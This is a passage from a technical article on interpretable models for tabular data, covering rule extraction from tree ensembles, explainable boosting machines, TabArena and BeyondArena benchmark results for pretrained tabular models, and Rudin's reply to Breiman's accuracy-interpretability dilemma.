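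Their own method, SIRUS, selects rules by how often they occur in a forest. It allows each feature only about ten possible cut points, so nearly identical splits count as the same rule. It keeps the rules whose frequency exceeds a threshold, then drops any that add no new information. It combines the rest by ridge regression, which spreads weight among similar rules instead of picking one, and it allows no negative weights. Frequent rules are nearly always short, with one or two conditions.

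For the Los Angeles ozone data, SIRUS reduced about 9,000 trees to 11 rules. The most frequent rule appears in 29% of the trees and predicts an ozone level of 7 if the temperature is below 65°F and 19 otherwise. Each rule gives one value if its condition is met and another if it isn't. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the value from each rule by that rule's weight and adds the results.

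To measure stability, Bénard and colleagues compare the lists of rules, *A* and *B*, learned from two versions of the data:

$$
\text{stability}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.
$$

A stability of 1 means identical lists and 0 means no rule in common. In *SIRUS* (2019), which deals with classification, a list of 16 rules for heart disease had a stability of 0.83 and was about as accurate as a forest. For German credit data, a list of 22 rules had a stability of 0.66, so about a third of the rules differed between lists. The test is fairly lenient because it compares models from ten-fold cross-validation, where any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases. Lists from two separate groups of borrowers would probably have less in common.

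Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures do not show whether another survey would produce the same ten income rules. With 32,000 candidate rules, many different sets of ten may predict about equally well.

### Imitating the ensemble

To make a small model, such as a single tree, faithful to the ensemble, a builder can train it on the ensemble's predictions instead of the original outcomes.

1. Collect or generate a large number of cases. They need no known outcomes.
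2. Record the ensemble's prediction for each case.
3. Grow a single tree that predicts these values.
4. Compare the tree with the ensemble on further cases.

Vidal and colleagues trace this idea to Breiman and Shang, who in 1996 called the result a born-again tree. The ensemble can label any number of generated cases, so the tree's lower splits don't have to be based on only a few. The labels also contain no random noise.

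Faithfulness is measured by the share of cases on which the simpler model and the ensemble agree or, for numeric predictions, by the gap between them. The result depends on which cases are tested. A tree may agree with the ensemble on 95% of typical applicants but much less often on unusual ones. Even among typical applicants, one in twenty would receive an explanation of a decision the ensemble did not make.

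A short list of rules can also imitate an ensemble. In *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, Hara and Hayashi merged the 744 regions of their XGBoost model into four rules, which recovered the four quarters in the data. The test error rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. On data about the heating needs of buildings, four rules looked sensible, predicting low heating loads for less compact buildings and high ones for the rest. But the error rose from 0.22 to 20.19, so the rules captured the broad pattern but lost nearly all the detail. An ordinary tree with 37 rules had an error of 168.19. In the longer version of the paper, the method chooses the number of rules automatically.

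Imitation also reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared their rule sets with imitation trees of the same size, from 5 to 30 rules, and the rule sets generally explained more of the variance in new outcomes. A case can match several rules from different trees, and their effects add up, but it reaches only one leaf in a single tree.

### One tree with exactly the same predictions

Vidal and colleagues look for the smallest single tree that makes the same decision as the ensemble in every possible case, including cases that never occur in the data.

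For the three loan trees, such a copy is easy to read. It first asks whether the debt is above 8 and approves everyone else. For people with larger debts it asks about age:

- At 35 or over, it approves.
- Above 28 and below 35, it approves if income is above 35.
- At 28 or under, it approves only if income is above 45 and debt is below 15.

This tree has only seven leaves and tests at most four conditions, although the ensemble has 18 regions, because many neighbouring regions lead to the same decision. A tree that also reproduced the average predictions would need at least 11 leaves, one for each different average. The seven-leaf tree still includes unnecessary conditions, as single trees usually do. The original applicant's branch has four conditions, "debt above 8", "age above 28", "age below 35" and "income above 35", although the second and fourth are enough to determine the decision.

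The search for the smallest copy works on boxes made of neighbouring cells, the spaces between adjacent cut points. If the ensemble makes the same decision throughout a box, no question is needed there. Otherwise the program tries every cut of the box *B* into two smaller boxes, *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>, and uses the depths it has already found for them:

$$
\Phi(B)=\min_{\text{cuts of }B}\Big(1+\max\{\Phi(B_1),\,\Phi(B_2)\}\Big),
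$$

where Φ is the smallest possible depth. If feature *j* has *H*<sub>*j*</sub> cut points, the number of boxes is the product of (*H*<sub>*j*</sub> + 1)(*H*<sub>*j*</sub> + 2)/2 over all features. That is 216 for the loan ensemble, but about 2.5 × 10<sup>36</sup> for 20 features with ten cut points each. Vidal and colleagues use several shortcuts to avoid most of this work and find the smallest tree for many practical data sets. The problem is still NP-hard, and so is merely checking that a given tree is a faithful copy.

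Finding the copy is only half the difficulty, since the smallest one may itself be enormous. Suppose 21 trees each ask about a different yes-or-no feature and vote accordingly. The whole ensemble has 42 leaves. A single tree has to keep asking until one side has 11 votes, and every order of questions leads to the same number of leaves:

$$
\binom{22}{11}=705{,}432 .
$$

Some of its branches contain all 21 questions. Vidal and colleagues prove that the smallest copy never needs to be deeper than the sum of the original trees' depths, and this example reaches that limit. They find that copies of real ensembles are usually much shallower. The example also shows that a single tree can be the wrong form for an explanation. The rule "approve if at least 11 of the 21 answers are yes" is easy to understand, but a tree can only represent it by listing the possibilities.

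For larger problems, *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) describes a faster version of the search, also from Vidal and colleagues, that produces a faithful tree but not necessarily the smallest one. On six problems, pruning the copies made them much simpler and did not seem to make their predictions worse. Many of the discarded regions did not help to classify any actual cases. A pruned copy may no longer match the ensemble everywhere, but the differences may affect only cases that do not occur in practice.

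An exact copy makes the same predictions as the ensemble, so its predictions are equally stable, but its questions can change much more from one sample to another. Suppose a different sample of borrowers raised one leaf of the third loan tree, for people with a debt above 8 and an age above 28, from 0.7 to 0.8. No applicant's average would rise by more than about 0.033. But the copy would now approve everyone over 28, and two of its questions, whether the applicant is under 35 and whether their income is above 35, would disappear.

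### Boosting that adds up to curves

The counting example is easy to understand because each tree uses one feature and the votes simply add up. Boosting with one-split trees always has this form. If tree *m* splits feature *j*(*m*) at *c*<sub>*m*</sub>, with a value of *a*<sub>*m*</sub> on the left and *b*<sub>*m*</sub> on the right, its prediction is

$$
f_m(x)=a_m+(b_m-a_m)\,[x_{j(m)}>c_m].
$$

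The boosted model adds these up, each multiplied by the learning rate ν. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, all the trees that split on the same feature can be put together:

$$
F(x)=F_0+\nu\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}g_j(x_j),
\qquad
g_j(x_j)=\nu\!\!\sum_{m:\,j(m)=j}\!\!(b_m-a_m)\,[x_j>c_m].
$$

The constant β<sub>0</sub> combines *F*<sub>0</sub> and all the *a*<sub>*m*</sub> terms. Each *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is a curve with one step at every cut point. In the earlier example with four cases, six boosted trees reduce to a single curve that starts at 1.21 and rises by 0.75, 4.03 and 0.85. For yes-or-no outcomes, the curves add up to the log-odds, not the probability.

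These curves are the model itself, so they show exactly how it makes predictions. A lender can calculate a prediction by reading one value from each curve. Sudjianto and Zhang, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, also want experts to be able to compare a model with what they know (*Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, 2021). For example, a credit model should predict more defaults as credit quality falls. With one curve per feature, experts can immediately see any departure from that pattern. Sudjianto and Zhang give additive models three and a half stars out of four both for explaining single predictions and for showing how the model behaves overall. They give decision trees four stars for single predictions but two and a half for overall behaviour.

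The restriction removes interactions between features. In the earlier example, where only young borrowers with low incomes default, the best curves for age and income together explain only two-thirds of the variance in the outcome.

### Explainable boosting machines

One remedy is to regroup the loan ensemble's rule formula into curves for single features and surfaces for pairs. Three of its six terms have one condition and belong to the curves for income, age and debt. The other three have conditions on two features and belong to the surfaces for income and debt, age and income, and debt and age. Trees with at most two splits on any path can always be regrouped this way. A surface can be drawn as a heat map, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the value. Sudjianto and Zhang stop at pairs because people cannot easily visualise a function of more than two features.

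Explainable boosting machines are boosted models built in two stages. They include only a few pairs of features, because a heat map for every pair would be too much to read.

1. The program takes the features in turn. For each one it grows a small tree that uses only that feature, fits it to the current residuals and adds a small fraction of it to the model.
2. After many rounds, it combines all the trees for each feature into one curve.
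3. It ranks the pairs of features by how much each could reduce the error that remains.
4. It boosts again with the best pairs, using only the two features of one pair in each tree, and combines the results into heat maps.

The finished model is

$$
F(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{j}g_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)\in P}g_{jk}(x_j,x_k),
$$

where *P* is the short list of pairs. A single pair is enough to fit the young borrowers with low incomes exactly, but effects that depend on three or more features at once are still out of reach.

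Heat maps also make the curves ambiguous. Suppose the four kinds of borrower are equally common. One correct description of the default risk has flat curves for age and income and a heat map that adds 1 for young borrowers with low incomes. Another starts from 0.25, and its curves add 0.25 for being young and 0.25 for having a low income, and subtract 0.25 for each characteristic the borrower lacks. Its heat map then adds 0.25 when the borrower has both characteristics or neither, and subtracts 0.25 when they have just one. Both versions give the same predictions, but someone who looked only at the first version's age curve would conclude that age has no effect. The usual solution is to make every heat map average zero across each row and column, which gives the second version.

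Sudjianto and Zhang include a requirement of this kind in GAMI-Net, a neural network with the same structure of curves and pairs. They describe its accuracy as competitive with explainable boosting machines. They also restrict the candidate pairs to features that matter on their own. This restriction keeps the model small but can cause it to miss a pattern completely. In Hara and Hayashi's data with four quarters, for example, each feature had a flat curve and only the pair was informative.

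The curves are likely to vary less from sample to sample than the questions in a single tree, because moving one cut point changes only one small step. Correlated features are the main exception. If savings rose exactly in line with income, the data would determine the sum of their two curves but not how to divide it. One sample might produce a steep curve for income and a flat one for savings, and another might produce the reverse, yet the predictions would be the same. Taking the features in turn tends to divide the effect between them. Fitting the model to several bootstrap samples and drawing all the resulting curves shows how much each one varies.

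## How much accuracy the ensemble buys, and whether a small model can match it

Whether a readable model is good enough depends on how much more accurate the alternatives are. For data in tables, boosted trees were the usual choice for many years, but neural networks pretrained on millions of other tables now lead the main public benchmarks.

### How TabArena compares models

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) started *TabArena*, a leaderboard that they update as new models appear. From 1,053 data sets in earlier benchmarks, they kept 51, discarding duplicates, very small data sets, images converted to tables, and prediction problems that nobody would need to solve in practice. All 51 have between 500 and 250,000 training cases and suit a random split into training and test cases. The outcome is a class in 38 of them and a number in 13.

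A model can enter in three versions. The default version uses standard settings. For the tuned version, a program tries the standard settings and 200 random ones, and keeps whichever does best in cross-validation. For the tuned and ensembled version, it takes a weighted average of models with different settings. The program fits every setting eight times, each time leaving out a different eighth of the training data, and averages the results. A tuned and ensembled LightGBM therefore uses up to 201 × 8 = 1,608 boosted models for each training set, and even the default version averages eight, so the versions that score best are much harder to interpret than a single boosted model.

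The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If models *A* and *B* have ratings *E*<sub>*A*</sub> and *E*<sub>*B*</sub>, the probability that *A* has the lower error is

$$
P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}} .
$$

The rating scale assigns 1,000 to a random forest with default settings. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%.

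### Where tree ensembles stand in late 2026

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the October 2026 leaderboard, which had 99 entries, in *TabAbax*, a report on their own pretrained model. An Elo rating reflects how often a model wins but not by how much, so the table also gives the average gap between a model's error and the lowest error any model reached on the same data set.

| Model | Version | Elo | Gap to the best |
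|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | Default | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 (pretrained) | Default | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | Default | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP (ordinary neural network) | Tuned and ensembled | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM | Tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Tuned and ensembled | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | Tuned and ensembled | 1,359 | 17.8% |
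| Explainable boosting machine | Tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | Tuned and ensembled | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Random forest | Default | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | Tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, Kumo-Tabular would beat the best version of LightGBM about 96% of the time, and LightGBM would beat the best random forest about 80% of the time. LightGBM ranked 25th of the 99 entries, CatBoost 27th and XGBoost 36th. Almost every entry above them was pretrained.

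The order of the three boosting programs means little. LightGBM's lead of about ten points over CatBoost corresponds to winning 52% of the time, and CatBoost has the smaller average gap. In *Position*, Oh (2026) compared pairs of top models from ten public leaderboards, including one for tabular data. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of three tests: its lead had to be more than tiny compared with the variation between tasks, it had to win more than 60% of the tasks, and its lead had to survive the removal of a fifth of them.

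The top places are still changing. On 16 November 2026 the leaderboard had 109 entries, according to Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), another developer's report on its own models. Kumo-Tabular and a newer version of LimiX-2 were in the top three, and Neuralk-AI's Seldon was fourth. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) notes that researchers from the lab behind TabPFN help to run TabArena. It says there is no reason to suspect anything improper, but that independent organisers would be preferable. The concern is smaller now that models from other organisations have overtaken TabPFN.

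### What pretraining adds

A forest or a boosted model learns only from the table it is given, whereas a pretrained model has already learned from a huge number of other tables how outcomes tend to depend on features. Most of these tables are artificial, and Neuralk-AI describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. A program draws a random network of variables, in which each variable is a random function of some of the others. Some variables become features and one becomes the outcome.
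2. The neural network receives the resulting table with some of the outcomes hidden, and training adjusts the network to predict them.
3. After many such tables, training ends. For a real table, the network takes the training cases, their outcomes and the new cases as its input, and predicts the new outcomes without any further training.

The first training stage that Cheng and colleagues describe uses 32 million tables, in 500,000 steps of 64 tables each. In some of these models, the random functions include tree ensembles, so the network also learns the sudden jumps that trees represent well.

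These models need no tuning for each new table, but they are no easier to explain than a forest. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and no branches that a reader could follow to a prediction.

### Large data sets and data that change over time

A test can be too easy if the data are split randomly into training and test cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people working with the same card transaction records. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split is appropriate. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, and needs test transactions that all come later than the training ones. Other applications need a test on whole groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital or country.

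*Beyond IID* introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets with up to a million training cases each, covering all three kinds of test. In June 2026, pretrained models led on small data sets and on random divisions, and they were competitive on later cases when there were at most 100,000 training cases. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks still did better on new groups and on larger data sets.

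Newer pretrained models have narrowed these gaps. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own model, says the model was the most accurate overall when it came out in September. Ordinary tuned neural networks still did better on new groups, later cases and large data sets. With the larger data sets left out, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older methods on later cases and new groups. However, Prior Labs gave its models the group labels for some data sets, which differs slightly from BeyondArena's usual procedure.

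BeyondArena gives a rating of 1,000 to XGBoost with default settings, while TabArena gives it to a random forest, so their ratings are not comparable. In October 2026, Kumo-Tabular had a BeyondArena rating of 1,429. Tuned and ensembled versions of LightGBM, XGBoost and random forests had 1,150, 1,113 and 951. At those ratings, Kumo-Tabular would beat LightGBM about 83% of the time, compared with 96% on TabArena. Part of the difference may come from missing results, because a model that cannot handle a data set gets a simpler method's score instead.

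In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to predict whether trees or neural networks will do better on a given data set. They tested hundreds of measurable properties, including size, missing values and overlap between features, on TabArena's 51 data sets. None was reliably linked to the gap in performance. Rules learned from 50 of the data sets predicted the winner on the remaining one little better than always naming the usual winner did. With so few data sets, the tests could easily have missed a real but modest link. OmniTabBench covers more data sets, but Herre and colleagues note that it relies on public repositories instead of a set checked by hand.

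### The cost of a prediction

Boosted trees are still much faster at making predictions. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 153 classification data sets. CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds on one ordinary processor core, while four pretrained models, all older than the current leaders, took 151 to 1,275 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The best of the four had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.876 for untuned CatBoost. A system that must check a card payment within two milliseconds cannot use such a model directly.

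Tanna and colleagues therefore trained XGBoost to imitate the pretrained models. A pretrained model receives the outcomes of the training cases as input, so when it predicts those same cases, it mostly repeats their outcomes with near certainty. To avoid this, the researchers hid the outcomes of a fifth of the cases at a time and collected the predictions for that fifth. The best single imitation had an AUC of 0.882 and took 1.9 milliseconds, but it kept only about a fifth of the pretrained model's advantage over CatBoost.

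The imitation outscored CatBoost by 0.011 on data sets with at most 21 features, but by only 0.001 on those with more. On a data set about internet advertisements with 1,558 features, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.978, the pretrained model 0.972 and the imitation 0.950. Each imitation had 300 trees, each up to six levels deep, so it was fast but not readable.

The difference in speed depends heavily on the model. Neuralk-AI reports that among the ten best entries on TabArena, the typical time to predict 1,000 cases ranged from under 0.1 seconds to over 8 seconds, although the entries ran on different hardware. TabPFN-3.5 can process the training cases once, store the results and then make new predictions in well under a second. Beyond about 128,000 training cases, the initial processing time grows with the square of the number of cases.

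### Breiman's conflict and Rudin's reply

The leaderboards seem to support Breiman, who gave single trees top marks for interpretability and forests top marks for accuracy. He called the conflict between interpretability and accuracy the "Occam dilemma", after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

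Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this conflict usually disappears when outcomes are noisy. She starts from the Rashomon effect, Breiman's term for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well.

A large set of good models contains a few complicated ones and many small variations on them. Simple models can often come close to complicated ones. For example, a smoother curve near a wavy one may give almost the same predictions. If the set is large enough to include the smoother curve, at least one good model is simple.

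Noise enlarges this set because it makes complicated patterns harder to learn. Suppose we fit two linear regressions to 1,000 training cases. One has three coefficients and misses part of the true pattern, which adds 0.5 to its average squared error. The other has 50 coefficients and can represent the pattern exactly. If the noise has variance σ², estimating *p* coefficients from *n* cases adds about σ²*p*/*n* to the error. The table gives the total error, including the noise itself.

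| Noise variance | 3 coefficients | 50 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.503 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10.53 | 10.50 |
| 100 | 100.8 | 105 |

With little noise, the simple model's error is 43% higher than the larger regression's. With a noise variance of 10 the two are about equal, and with 100 the simple model is better. Noise would hurt tree ensembles less than it hurts the larger regression, because averaging and early stopping limit overfitting. In practice, heavy noise is therefore more likely to make the small model about as accurate as the ensemble than clearly better.

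The argument also requires that a simple model of the right kind can approximate the true pattern, which is not always possible. Neuralk-AI tested pretrained models on an artificial problem with eight yes-or-no features, where the outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, and 5% of the labels are reversed. A person can state this rule in one sentence, but a tree needs 256 leaves to represent it. A tree that uses only seven of the eight features does no better than guessing, and neither does a sum of curves and heat maps. Three of the pretrained models reached the highest possible accuracy, about 95%, while most of the others stayed below 70%.

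Counting equally good models can also mislead if the comparison includes only small models. On three of the four data sets in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, thousands of small trees fitted the data almost as well as the best small tree, but this doesn't show that any of them is as accurate as a forest.

### Searching for the best small tree

Even if an accurate small tree exists, a greedy algorithm may not find it. Rudin says Breiman judged all decision trees by CART, the greedy program that he and his colleagues published in 1984. An optimal sparse tree is instead the best result of a search over whole trees. In a common version, the search minimises

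$$
\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves},
$$

where λ is the penalty for each leaf.

Suppose an outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two features, *A* and *B*, is true. Each is true for half of all cases, independently of the other. A third feature, *C*, matches the outcome 60% of the time. Splitting on *A* or *B* alone doesn't improve accuracy, so a greedy algorithm splits on *C* first. With λ = 0.01, stopping there gives a score of 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. If the algorithm continues, it has to split on both *A* and *B* within each group, which takes eight leaves and gives a score of 0.08. The optimal tree splits only on *A* and *B*, classifies every case correctly with four leaves and scores 0.04.

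The search does not have to examine every tree. A split adds at least one leaf, so splitting a group is not worthwhile if its misclassified cases make up less than a share λ of the training data. One of the programs that Rudin cites also uses a tree ensemble to guide the search. She reports that such programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets, although the problem is NP-complete in the worst case.

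Rudin gives no table comparing the errors of these trees with those of current ensembles. TabArena's leaderboard does not provide this comparison either, because it includes no single decision trees, though it does include other models that people can read.

### Where small models keep up

Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and optimal sparse trees. She thinks Breiman had only linear models and greedy trees in mind. An additive model of reoffending, for example, can let the risk fall with age and then level off, whereas a linear model must change it by the same amount for every extra year.

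She changed her mind because of a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included dispatchers' notes and records of cables going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds. Engineers could also see what the simple model was doing, and their comments helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions.

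Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, described a similar case in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 features were all equally accurate on new cases, and nothing he added to represent interactions helped. His scorecard did slightly better than a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, while Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data. Both examples come from people who built the simple models themselves, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

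TabArena gives a broader comparison that includes explainable boosting machines, which consist of curves and a few heat maps. They rank above random forests in the overall table. The next table separates the two kinds of task, using the tuned and ensembled version of each model. The ratings are calculated separately for each kind of task, so only ratings in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Elo, classes | Gap to the best, classes | Elo, numbers | Gap to the best, numbers |
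|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 20.1% | 1,444 | 11.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 1,185 | 25.0% | 1,183 | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

In classification, the explainable boosting machine is nearly as accurate as ordinary boosting. LightGBM would beat it about 66% of the time, and their average gaps differ by less than three percentage points. This is good evidence against the view that a readable model must be less accurate than a forest. However, these entries average several models. When the outcome is a number, the average is still a sum of curves and heat maps, but an average of probabilities is not, so a single readable model might do slightly worse.

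### Where they fall short

When the outcome is a number, LightGBM would beat the explainable boosting machine about 89% of the time, and linear models are far behind every other model in the table. The explainable boosting machine's curves for single features and terms for pairs of features evidently miss something in many of these 13 data sets.

The pretrained models are a more serious challenge to Rudin's position. She wrote in July 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that they couldn't make one. On TabArena's classification tasks, Kumo-Tabular now has a rating of 1,920 and an average gap to the best result of 5.7%, compared with 22.1% for the explainable boosting machine. If noise caused nearly all of the explainable boosting machine's error, no other model could do so much better. But these are averages, and a few data sets with little noise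 could account for much of the difference.

Some results suggest that noisy data can also contain patterns that standard methods miss. On one nine-feature data set that Tanna and colleagues tested, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.721 and a pretrained model had 0.766. Both scores are far from perfect, so the outcomes are probably noisy, but the pretrained model still picked up a pattern that CatBoost had not.

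Rudin accepts that complex models predict better when the features determine the outcome almost completely, as in image recognition. If a picture contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair". Breiman's handwritten digits are one such case, and a single tree had an error of 17.1% on them, compared with 6.2% for a forest.

Small models are thus most likely to match the accuracy of larger ones when outcomes are noisy and the features have fairly separate effects, as in Hoadley's credit data. Larger models can have a bigger advantage when there is little noise, the outcome depends on combinations of many features, and there are enough cases to learn those combinations. They also seem to have an advantage in predicting an exact number.

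Nobody knows the level of noise beforehand, so a large error alone does not show whether a small model is missing a pattern or has already captured everything the features can reveal. In the household-income example, boosted trees explained almost twice as much of the variance as a tree with four leaves, so a good part of the tree's error was not noise. Fitting an ensemble or a pretrained model to the same data is therefore a useful check, even for someone who intends to use the small model.
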